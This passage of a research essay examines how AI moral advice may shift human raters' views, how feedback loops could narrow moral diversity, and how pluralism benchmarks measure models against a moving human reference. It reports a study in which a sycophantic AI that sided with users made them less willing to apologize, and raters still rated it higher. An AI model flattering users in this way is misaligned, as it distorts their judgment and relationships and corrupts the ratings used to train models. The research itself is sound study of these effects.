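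Real chatbots don't usually argue from a single principle, but even evenly balanced advice could move a pool of raters if people accept one kind more readily. Across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, Wolff found that deontological advice made people more deontological, while utilitarian advice had little effect. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also reports that people moved further toward AI advice when it was deontological. If deontological advice moved people by ten points and utilitarian advice moved nobody, users who got equal amounts of each would shift by five points on average.

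The American bridge experiments seem to show the opposite. Most people already reject pushing the stranger, so much of the gap there probably came from utilitarian advice in favor of it. The more demanding advice isn't always more influential, either. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people followed AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty but not advice that encouraged honesty. Which advice has more influence seems to depend on the question, so developers would have to measure this for the kinds of cases their raters judge.

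### What happens with ordinary advice

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the advice or told the chatbot what to argue. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that was closer to everyday use. The trial had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, and 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice. But people can follow health advice without changing any moral view.

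The policy conversations in DeliberationBench are probably the best evidence that ordinary chatbots shift people's views in a common direction, since six models had similar effects on which proposals gained support. On policy questions, a chatbot can bring up costs and consequences that most people haven't considered, while its advice on a family quarrel depends more on the user's account of it.

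*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own past with an AI model over eight rounds. Half used a version that took the user's side about as often as commercial models did, and half used one that didn't flatter them. Those who used the flattering version rated their own behavior as more right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Every participant used a chatbot, so part of the difference may have come from the non-flattering version making people more self-critical.

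If the cashier and her sister both used the flattering version, their opinions about who was right would move further apart, but over many quarrels such shifts could largely cancel out in the average. Both sisters would also be less inclined to apologize, and those shifts would add up because they go in the same direction. The advice could therefore lower a rater pool's support for apologies while leaving its average verdicts on who was right almost unchanged. The experiment measured only how people judged their own side of a conflict, so it remains to be tested whether they would also expect fewer apologies from strangers in a rating task.

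Participants also rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the model that gave them for similar questions. Developers who train on such ratings would reward the advice that made people less willing to apologize.

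## Does a shared adviser narrow the range of moral views?

If AI advice brings people's moral views closer together, a rater pool will usually contain fewer people with minority views, even when its average still matches the public's. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns of a "monoculture of advice," in which people who consult similar AI systems make increasingly similar decisions, but calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown." Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulated people, and experiments with real people show much weaker signs of narrowing.

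### A loop that counts the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes how a shared adviser could trap a population in a false belief. In its mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all estimate the same unknown number, μ. At each step:

1. Each person takes a new measurement of μ, which contains some random error, and averages it with her earlier ones.
2. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs, after discounting each person's stated confidence by a factor λ₁.
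3. Each person combines the AI's announced belief with her own measurements, after discounting the AI's confidence by a factor λ₂.

Confidence here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Precisions add when sources are independent, but these sources aren't. The AI's belief already includes what each person told it, yet each person treats that belief as new evidence. The AI then learns from the person's updated belief and makes the same mistake.

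A round trip starts with the AI adding up the confidence of N − 1 people, each discounted by λ₁, and ends with each person taking back the total, discounted by λ₂. The confidence they started with has then been multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, people still learn the true value in the long run, because new measurements keep enough influence to correct old errors. If it is greater than 1, old evidence gains weight on every trip until new measurements have too little influence to correct it. Random errors in the earliest measurements then largely determine where beliefs settle, and the probability of settling on the true value is zero. All 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1 ended at a false value.

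With N = 101, there are 100 people and the product is 100 × λ₁ × λ₂. If both trust factors are 0.08, the product is 0.64, so the confidence passed back shrinks with each round trip. If both are 0.12, it is 1.44, and after ten round trips the original confidence has grown about 38-fold without any new evidence. When the two factors are equal, the threshold is 0.1, so beliefs can lock in even when people and the AI discount each other's confidence by almost 90%.

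That makes lock-in look easier than it probably is. The researchers note that trust in each member of a group tends to fall as the group grows. If the AI gives 100 people together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ is 0.01. The product then exceeds 1 only if λ₂ exceeds 1, meaning people trust the AI's belief more than their own. The model also leaves out fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge that don't depend on users, both of which work against lock-in.

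### Moral views have no μ to measure

The theorem assumes that μ has a true value and that people can measure it. These assumptions fit a question about the store's protocol, but not one about whether the cashier owes her sister an apology. Of the theorem's conclusions, only the loss of diversity applies to moral views.

The model is a limited guide to moral disagreement. People in it disagree only because their measurements contain errors, so they also end up agreeing below the threshold, but on the true value. Two people with different ideas about family loyalty may still disagree after seeing plenty of evidence.

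Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, use a model in which such differences last. People on a social network read one another's posts after an AI has edited them. Each person holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and updates it by the rule

new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion in the posts she reads

where s is her stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI moves every post part of the way toward a fixed point, so it acts like an "invisible neighbor" who never changes position.

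Suppose everyone has an s of 0.2 and reads everyone's posts equally, and the average opinion starts at 0.5. The AI moves each post a fifth of the way toward 0.7. After one round, the average has risen by 0.032. People then write posts that reflect their new opinions, the AI edits those too, and the average eventually settles about 0.089 above where it started. The gap between any two people shrinks to a fifth of its original size, but conversation would narrow it just as much without the AI, because the amount of narrowing in this case depends only on s.

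Using different chatbots may not protect much against such a shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models from five families to improve or draft posts on 13 contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still changed the opinions in the posts, and models from different families mostly shifted them in the same direction. For example, they tended to make posts about atheism less favorable to it.

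### Simulated people agree too easily

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also simulates the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents started with beliefs from a Reddit debate forum. On one of the four topics, they disagreed about whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down when she was ill. The same model also played an authority that read all 100 beliefs and announced a summary. The agents took the authority for an expert and revised their beliefs after hearing the summary.

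On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale rather than in the middle. In the Ginsburg debate, they began in two camps with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. If people behaved this way, one of the two camps would disappear.

But AI models are poor stand-ins for people in group discussions. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) put 2,788 Americans in groups of four and had each group discuss one of 107 statements, including moral ones such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Each person privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, exchanged posts and messages with the other three members in turn, and rated the statement again. The researchers then had AI models play the same people, starting from each person's background, initial opinion and first post.

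The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ratings within each group. In the groups set aside for testing, disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents played by the model Llama 3.1 8B. When humans instead of an AI labeled the opinions in a sample of 20 groups, disagreement fell by about 0.1 among people and 0.33 among agents, so the AI labeling did not cause the gap.

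The simulated agents moved too far toward their partners' opinions and gave up extreme positions too readily. Training the model on human conversations reduced the fall in disagreement to 0.06, less than among people. How much a simulated crowd converges therefore depends heavily on how its model was trained. The groups in *DEBATE* had no central authority and used a different model, so we can't use these figures to work out how much to discount the 100-agent result, but they suggest that it overstates how quickly people would come to agree.

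Adding people to a simulated crowd may also preserve variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants in a network revised one another's stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

### What people typed into ChatGPT

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* looked for narrowing in real use by analyzing WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped into ever broader clusters. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

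They scored diversity by drawing pairs of concepts at random and finding the smallest cluster that contained both. If that cluster is very broad for most pairs, the concepts have little in common and the score is close to 1. If all the concepts are identical, the score is 0.

Over the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models, but when they removed conversations that looked automated, it rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The overall trend is therefore only mixed evidence that chatbot use narrows what people talk about.

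The dates when the website switched model versions provide somewhat better evidence. If newer versions have learned from more recent human data, a feedback loop should speed up the loss of diversity after each switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches the researchers could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis also pointed to lower diversity after switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

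However, the score measures the subjects people raise, not their opinions about them. It would fall if users began to ask only about abortion, even if they held every possible view on it, and it could stay high if they all adopted the chatbot's views on fifty subjects. A new version may also attract different questions because it is better at certain tasks. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.

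### One target or many

Research on writing style gives a clearer account of when a shared AI system erases differences. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models authors who gradually adapt their style to an AI's suggestions. In the long run, their styles become identical if they all adapt toward the same target, but if each author has a different target, each settles at their own and the differences between targets remain.

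Most people would presumably fall somewhere between these cases. Let c be the strength of the pull toward the AI's style, from 0 to 1. An author's style then settles at

long-run style = (1 − c) × preferred style + c × AI's style

If c is the same for every author, subtracting one author's equation from another's cancels the AI's style. The gap between any two authors therefore shrinks to 1 − c times the gap between their preferred styles, or 40% of it when c = 0.6.

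Retraining the AI on what the authors write changes the point they all move toward but doesn't shrink the gap any further. This differs from the lock-in model because each author keeps moving back toward her preferred style, however often the loop repeats.

Personalization preserves more of the gap. If each author has her own version of the AI, and a fraction ρ of its new training data comes from her own writing while the rest comes from everyone's, the remaining fraction of the gap is

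(1 − c) / (1 − ρc)

With c still at 0.6, 57% of the gap remains when ρ is 0.5, and all of it remains when ρ is 1. Thejaswi and colleagues prove these results for idealized authors and support them with simulations of invented ones. They say the results concern style, not opinion.

Moral ratings would behave in much the same way. Suppose three people rate how strongly the cashier owes her sister an apology, from 0 to 100, and give 90, 70 and 10. If the chatbot's position is 20 and c is 0.5, their ratings settle at 55, 45 and 15. The gaps between them have halved, but if a rating above 50 counts as "yes," the second person has switched to "no," leaving one person in favor of an apology instead of two. A minority position can therefore disappear from yes-or-no ratings while people's underlying views still differ.

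To test whether moral views follow this model, researchers would need to know whether people have a stable moral outlook that keeps pulling them back after they take advice. They would have to follow the same people for months, since two weeks is too short to show where views settle. They would also need to measure c and check whether chatbots give different people the same verdict.

A chatbot that sides with whoever is asking gives the cashier and her sister different verdicts, so it may act more like a personalized target than a common one. That would preserve their disagreement, but it would also make it harder for each of them to change her mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a "trust trap," in which an assistant that matches a person's past preferences earns her trust, so she uses it more, and it keeps her tied to those preferences.

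### Experiments with people

The policy conversations in *DeliberationBench* directly test whether chatbot advice narrows the range of views. Hewitt and colleagues measured participants' views on a scale from 0 to 10. After the conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 on US political issues and by 0.10 on questions about chatbots. In the deliberative polls, it had fallen by 0.13.

The increase was not clearly different from the change among people who had discussed travel (p = 0.07), so it doesn't establish that chatbots spread opinion out. But there was no sign of narrowing, even though all six chatbots had similar effects on average views. One ten-minute conversation can't show what happens after years of advice, and people may respond differently on moral questions.

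People narrow their differences when they talk to each other, and a chatbot may help them do so. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with an AI that asked about their reasoning without recommending an answer. Others reflected in writing or watched an unrelated video. During the discussion, the gap between a group's two most extreme opinions on a seven-point scale fell by an average of 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after writing and 0.56 after the AI.

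Li and colleagues suggest that the AI may have prepared people for deeper agreement. But the groups that watched the video also converged, so much of the narrowing came from the discussion itself. The researchers also designed this AI to be neutral and caution that it doesn't represent ordinary chatbots.

If AI influence spreads through conversation, comparing individual users may not reveal it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed politics in small groups while an AI suggested messages. Heavy and light users of the suggestions did not clearly differ in how far their final opinions were from those of the people around them. The paper's explanation is that the AI changed the whole network, which would affect light users too. If so, researchers would have to compare whole groups given different kinds of advice.

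### Learning that most people disagree

A chatbot might also weaken minority views by telling people what others think. If it says that most people would side with the cashier, someone who disagrees learns that she is in the minority, even if the chatbot gives no argument.

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested the effect of such information without a chatbot. Each of 2,159 participants judged two of 135 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, then said how confident they were. Some participants then saw what percentage of Reddit users agreed with them, and everyone judged the dilemmas again. The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed their verdict or became less confident.

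Among people who saw only these percentages, 27.3% of judgments weakened when the participant was in the minority, compared with 7.9% when the participant was in the majority. When participants saw no information about other people's views, 5.3% of judgments weakened. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the minority, so those in it may have differed from the majority in other ways. But greater disagreement was still associated with more weakening after the researchers adjusted for initial confidence.

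A small minority can still grow, as in the earlier example of AI counterarguments, but a larger one may shrink. Suppose people switched sides as often as their judgments weakened. A 40% minority would lose about 11 points and gain about 5 from the majority, ending near 34%. A 15% minority would grow, losing about 4 points and gaining nearly 7.

The real switching rates must be lower, since many people only became less confident. The calculation is also less reliable for the small minority, because in 105 of the 135 dilemmas at least 30% of Reddit users were in the minority. Judgments weakened more often as disagreement grew, so the 3% of people who blame the cashier's parents might give way much more often than the participants in this study did.

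People may be more likely to keep their moral views when like-minded people support them. Some participants saw how certain each side was, and their judgments were less likely to weaken when more people on their own side were certain. The evidence is weaker for participants in the minority. Their judgments weakened 18.1% of the time when their side was at least as certain as the majority and 20.3% when it was less certain, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues point out that such support can protect mistaken views as well as sound ones.

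### What would count as evidence of narrowing

Nobody seems to have shown that repeated advice from one chatbot narrows a population's moral views. The claim that a shared adviser can lock people into a false belief is theoretical and applies only to questions with a true answer, while the claim that opinions collapse toward one extreme is based on simulated agents. Evidence from people supports the more modest claims that discussion groups converge somewhat and that people who learn they are in the minority often become less sure of their moral judgments.

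A randomized experiment could test whether a shared adviser narrows the range of moral views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests a browser extension that changes chatbots' answers, which would let outside researchers run such an experiment without an AI company's help. They could give some communities a single moral adviser and others a mixture of advisers with different outlooks, then compare the spread of moral judgments over several months. Assigning whole communities would also capture any influence that reached people through their friends.

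## What pluralism benchmarks can and cannot detect

Developers can check whether a model reflects the range of people's moral views by running a pluralism benchmark, which compares the model's answers with a group of people's answers (the *human reference*). The benchmark can detect that a model leaves out views the group holds. But it uses the reference as its standard, so it can't detect whether AI advice has already changed the group's views.

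### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani use the same categories in their survey of research up to October 2026.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting every reasonable answer. Asked about the cashier, a model would explain why some people think she owes her sister an apology, why most think she doesn't, and why a few blame the parents. *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a perspective someone specifies, such as that of a devout Catholic or a labor lawyer. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. If 15% of adults favor an apology, the model should recommend one about 15% of the time.

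A model can gain one kind of pluralism while losing another. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of diversity to training that removes poor answers and combines several views in one longer answer. A model that always gives the same balanced summary does badly on a test of distributional pluralism, but each user may see more views than they would from a model that recommends an apology to 15% of users and doesn't mention one to the rest.

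Steering needs a separate test because a model can respond to an instruction without following it accurately. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how far the model's answers are from the specified group's before and after the instruction. Suppose 40% of devout adults favor an apology, and a model favors one 10% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to answer as a devout adult. The instruction 
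moves the model in the right direction but too far, so its error grows from 30 points to 50.

Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani collected, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a group of people to compare the model with. Only four of those dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of the four examined a country or demographic group separately. This research therefore doesn't show whether models cover the range of views among, say, devout adults, let alone among people who have never asked a chatbot for advice.

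### How a small distance can hide a lost view

Tests of distributional pluralism need a measure of how far apart two sets of percentages are. A common choice is the *total variation distance*:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all answers, of |people's share − model's share|

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match people's.

Wu and Bodhwani give an example with three possible answers. People choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which looks like a good match, although the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chooses. A model that splits 60%, 30% and 10% has the same distance but still gives all three answers.

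Other measures give these two models different scores. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of percentages with the average of the two, and it is more sensitive to an answer's percentage dropping to zero.

| Model's answers | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (maximum 0.69) | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.10 | 0.040 | 1 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0 |

Even 0.040 wouldn't alarm anyone who saw it alone. The related Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated from people to model, becomes infinite whenever the model never gives an answer that somebody gave. This exposes the loss but not its size, because the divergence is infinite whether the model has dropped answers given by 10% of people or by 0.1%. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting an overall distance together with a separate check for support preservation, which the first model in the table would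 fail.

Measures for questions with ordered answers can also miss the loss of a view. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) used the Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA, a benchmark of 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center's panel of Americans. This distance multiplies the share of a model's answers that must move to match people's answers by the number of steps they must move. One question asks how high a priority the government should give to increasing education spending. About 54% of people called it a top priority, 34% important, 8% a lower priority, and 4% said it should not be done. If a model turned all the "should not be done" answers into "a lower priority", the distance would be only 0.04 of a step, even though outright opposition had disappeared.

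On open-ended questions, a model may miss every human answer. Jo gave a small Llama model questions from a game show in which 100 people name, for example, something people read besides books. On about 30% of the questions, none of the model's answers matched anything the people had said. Training the model on human answers to other questions reduced this to 20%.

Rare answers are also hard to detect by sampling. If 3% of a model's answers blame the cashier's parents and a researcher samples 32 answers, there is a 38% chance that this view never appears, so its absence is weak evidence that the model no longer produces it. Like a small rater pool, a small reference set can also miss the view, and then nobody will check whether the model's answers include it.

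To assess Overton pluralism, researchers need to measure both coverage, the share of the reference's views that the model presents, and validity, the share of the model's views that appear in the reference. If the reference contains five views and the model presents only the two most common, its validity is 100% but its coverage is 40%. Neither measure can detect a view that is missing from both the reference and the model's answer.

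### Models and people on everyday dilemmas

The dataset that Russo and colleagues built from a Reddit forum is one of the closest tests of the kind of question the cashier might ask. Each judgment is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable", so the total variation distance is the gap between the share of "acceptable" verdicts among commenters and the model's share.

The average gap was 0.25 for the OpenAI models the researchers tested and 0.28 for Anthropic's Claude models. A mixture of answers from several companies' models did slightly better, at 0.22. On the dilemmas that divided commenters most evenly, the gap for the OpenAI models rose to about 0.34. If commenters split 55 to 45, a gap of that size could mean a model sided with the majority 89% of the time. The models often gave nearly the same verdict each time the researchers asked.

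Chance accounts for only a small part of this. The dataset averages 32 human judgments per dilemma, and the researchers asked each model the same number of times. A model with exactly the right probability would typically miss by about 0.07 on an evenly split dilemma.

Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 categories, such as honesty and compassion. The ten values models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A chatbot might therefore give the cashier the same verdict as most people would, but justify it much more often by saying that she is entitled to make her own choices.

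*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with newer models. On 500 short moral cases, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each matched the human majority 88–89% of the time. In one set of cases about everyday wrongdoing, people and models also picked the principles behind their judgments from a list of ten. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles two judges shared by the number either picked. It averaged 0.42 between people, 0.69 between models and 0.35 between people and models. Only five people judged the cases, three to a case, so the study provides little evidence about minority views. But it suggests that someone who consults three chatbots may hear much the same reasons from each.

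Russo and colleagues reduced the gap in verdicts by giving models sets of values to consider, drawn in proportion to how often forum commenters mentioned them for that topic. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas. They report a fall from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas, but chance alone should produce a larger gap than 0.05 with 32 independent answers, so I would not put much weight on that figure.

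The method also makes a model's reasons resemble those given on the forum. If chatbots had already narrowed the reasons commenters give, the model would reproduce that narrowing and its benchmark score would improve.

This reference excluded some views from the start. The forum also lets commenters say that everyone is at fault, that nobody is, or that they need more information. Russo and colleagues dropped these verdicts, which made up 1.4% of comments. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no comparison, but it means a model gets no credit for answering that both sisters behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues simplified further when they used posts from the same forum to test models for flattery. They took the top comment as the community's verdict, which leaves out the minority view even when commenters split 60 to 40.

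### Counting the viewpoints in one answer

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people feel that a single answer represents them. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 of them political. The others include whether family should always stick together and whether it is acceptable for a person with no money to steal food from a supermarket.

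The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans through Prolific and gave each of them three questions. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight AI models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4. Its score on a question is the proportion of viewpoints it covers.

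On gun control, participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them (people who wanted stricter laws and people with a mixed position), for a score of 0.33. The other seven models covered none. Across all 60 questions, the models' adjusted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. The best answers from all eight models combined would have covered only 69% of the viewpoints.

A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The two versions can give very different results. On conversion therapy for gay people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of participants held one of those two. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine viewpoints, but only 6.6% of participants held one of those four.

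About 60 people answered each question, so 6.6% is four people, one for each viewpoint. The unweighted score can therefore depend on how one participant rated an answer, while the weighted score barely changes if a model ignores that person. Neither score is a reliable test for a view like blaming the cashier's parents. 3% of the public hold that view, so a sample of 60 has a 16% chance of including no one who does.

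The procedure also exposes participants to AI. They vote on one another's statements after reading eight AI answers to the same question, and those votes define the viewpoints. For the 45 nonpolitical questions, the researchers also used AI to write the first statements that participants voted on. If the AI answers swayed some participants, the benchmark might find fewer viewpoints than participants held when they arrived. Comparing the votes with the views participants wrote down beforehand would show whether this happened.

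### Scores for newer models

New surveys are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate an answer. They used these predictions to score three models from the second half of 2025 on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, while the older o4-mini scored 0.36. Newer models were not consistently more pluralistic. However, the predictions had overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10, so only Gemini 3 Pro's score is clearly lower than the others.

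*CogGym* (2026) includes more recent models, but compares them with people on cognitive rather than moral tasks. On text tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's answers had a divergence of 0.10 from people's, compared with 0.05 for a human reference and 0.28 for random answers. A model can be fairly close to people's distribution of answers on these tasks and still be far from it on moral dilemmas.

Benchmark scores may also overstate the range of views that users see. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the claims people make in free-form discussions, and reports that models cover fewer of those claims once a user reveals her own belief, as the cashier probably will in her first sentence.

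### When the reference moves

All these scores measure the distance between a model's answers and those of some group of people, and that distance can shrink because the people's views have changed. Suppose a model calls an act acceptable 90% of the time and 70% of people call it acceptable, so the distance is 0.20. If people take the model's advice over the next few years and their figure rises to 80%, the distance halves to 0.10 and the benchmark score improves, although the model hasn't changed.

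The problem gets harder to spot when the developer changes the model as well. The table compares three models with both references.

| Model's share of "acceptable" | Distance from earlier reference (70%) | Distance from later reference (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, the original model | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 85%, after retraining | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 70%, trained to match the earlier public | 0 | 0.10 |

A developer who tested the original model against the earlier reference and the retrained model against the later one would see the distance fall from 0.20 to 0.05. Only a third of that improvement comes from retraining, and the rest comes from the change in reference. A model that perfectly matches the earlier public does no better against the later reference than the original model does.

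Overton scores have the same weakness. If a model covers three of five viewpoints, its coverage is 60%. If people then stop holding one of the two it omits, its coverage rises to 75%. The validity of another model that presents all five would fall from 100% to 80%, because it still includes a view that is no longer in the reference. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer permits this change in the reference, because an answer can qualify when "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. An answer can also qualify if there is suggestive evidence in its favor, which could keep some unpopular views in the reference, but somebody has to judge the evidence.

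A moving reference can also make a model look worse. If people reacted against the chatbot's advice and their figure fell to 60%, the distance would grow to 0.30. And people's views change for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The effect on today's scores may be small. If a tenth of the people in a reference have taken AI moral advice and it moved their views by ten percentage points, the reference has moved by one point, and a distance of 0.20 becomes 0.19 or 0.21. That change is smaller than the difference between the OpenAI and Claude models on the Reddit dilemmas. If half of them had taken the advice, the reference would move by five points, enough to reverse the ranking of those models if the influence favored one company's.

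Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, describe the task behind pluralism benchmarks as predicting P(j | q, π), the probability of a judgment *j* on a question *q* in a population π. The notation doesn't include a date, although they mention that human judgments vary over time. Their main criticism is that a model can predict a population's judgments perfectly even if it can't justify any of them. This also applies when the population's views change, because a smaller distance between the model and the public doesn't show whether either has better reasons than before.

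### How exposed are the existing references?

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, which uses the distribution of survey answers in different countries, both appeared in 2023. Most of the people who answered the surveys they draw on had probably received little or no moral advice from AI. But if views have since changed, a model can do badly on these benchmarks by reflecting what people think now.

The Reddit judgments are from July to December 2024, by which time about a third of Americans had used a chatbot. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the forum attracts people who spend time online and are comfortable discussing personal matters publicly, and that its norms are probably Western. These users may also have tried chatbots earlier than most people. The researchers estimated commenters' age, gender and politics from their activity in other forums, but these estimates reveal little about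 whether a commenter had asked an AI for advice.

Researchers have good reason to prefer recent posts, because models train on Reddit and may have memorized the verdicts on older dilemmas. Russo and colleagues chose posts written after their OpenAI models' training data ended, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from the same forum from early 2025 to reduce overlap with training data. But commenters on later posts are more likely to have taken AI advice, so choosing later posts to limit memorization increases the risk that the commenters' verdicts reflect moral views they absorbed from a model.

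OvertonBench's participants matched the US public on age, gender, ethnicity and political party, but not on AI use. They came from Prolific, where people seem to use chatbots more than the public does, so the sample may resemble the public less than it appears to.

A benchmark score can depend more on the choice of reference group than on the choice of model. In the running example, 20% of unexposed people, 15% of the public and 11% of raters think the cashier owes an apology. A model that recommends an apology 10% of the time has a distance of 0.10 from unexposed people, 0.05 from the public and 0.01 from the raters. A developer that used its own raters as the reference would conclude that the model was almost perfectly pluralistic.

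### What a benchmark should record

Wu and Bodhwani want every pluralism result to come with an account of how researchers reached the people in the reference and collected their judgments. They also list the time of collection as a source of uncertainty in the reference. Benchmarks should go further and record the date of each judgment, not just the year of publication, because a dataset that took 18 months to collect may mix people with quite different exposure to AI moral advice.

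Pluralism benchmarks should also record participants' exposure to AI, using questions like those suggested earlier for comparing raters with the public. Participants should give their own views before they see any AI answers, and ideally answer the exposure questions after giving their judgments, so that the questions don't influence them. Researchers could then report a model's distance from exposed and unexposed people separately. If the model is much closer to the exposed group, that would be a warning sign that AI has influenced the group's views, but not proof, since AI users may have held different views to begin with.

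Finally, each benchmark needs to keep an earlier reference unchanged. Poole-Dayan and colleagues rightly say that benchmarks must keep up as public debate changes, but replacing the old reference would erase the evidence of how far the debate had moved. Researchers should keep the original individual answers, the exact wording and even the rarest response options, then report each model's distance from both the old and new references. They also need to keep some questions private, or later models will learn the answers in training.

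For Overton pluralism, the frozen reference would be a list of viewpoints. Researchers could check models against every view on either that list or a current one, so that a view wouldn't drop out of the test just because people stopped expressing it. The comparison would show which views had disappeared, but a chatbot wouldn't have to present all of them, since people give up some views for good reasons.

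OpinionQA could already serve as a frozen reference for questions about politics, religion and culture. Pew's panel is still running, so researchers could ask Americans the same questions today, add one about AI advice, and fill in a table like the one above with real numbers. The 2024 Reddit judgments could serve as the reference for family quarrels from now on, although they come from a self-selected group whose exposure to AI advice nobody measured.

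## Measuring whether minority positions survive from one rater cohort to the next

A developer that keeps an old list of moral positions can use it to check its raters as well as its models. A *rater cohort* is the group of raters recruited in one period, such as everyone a company hired in 2026. Suppose 3% of that cohort blame the cashier's parents and nobody in the 2028 cohort does. The position may have disappeared among raters, or the later cohort may, by chance, not include anyone who holds it. To tell which, the developer has to ask both cohorts the same questions, using far more people than usually rate a single item.

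### A procedure

A developer could follow minority positions like this:

1. Choose a set of dilemmas, fix their wording and keep them private.
2. Ask part of an early cohort open questions about each dilemma, such as who behaved badly, if anyone, and why. Two people then sort the answers into a list of positions and a list of reasons.
3. Ask the rest of the early cohort the same open questions, then have them choose from the lists. Their choices give each position's starting share.
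4. Put the same questions to every new cohort, with the same recruitment and pay, and ask about AI exposure at the end.
5. A week or two later, repeat the questions with everyone who took a minority position and a random sample of everyone else.

For each cohort, the developer reports the share of raters who hold each position, with its margin of error, the number of positions that raters gave in their own words, and the share of dissenters who dissented again. New cohorts also need the open-ended questions, because a fixed list can't reveal positions that emerged after it was written.

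Open-ended questions are also the ones raters are most tempted to answer with AI. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 57% of the researchers who had noticed AI-written answers excluded them, and 27% kept them with a label. Labeling is better here because it lets the developer count positions with and without the suspect answers.

How the answers are sorted can also change the number of positions counted. When Velutharambath and colleagues sorted 127 open answers from their own study, two of the researchers found 26 themes by hand. An AI model found two more, but it also split single themes into many near-duplicates, which would have inflated a count of positions. Whoever does the sorting should mix old and new answers so that their standards don't shift between cohorts.

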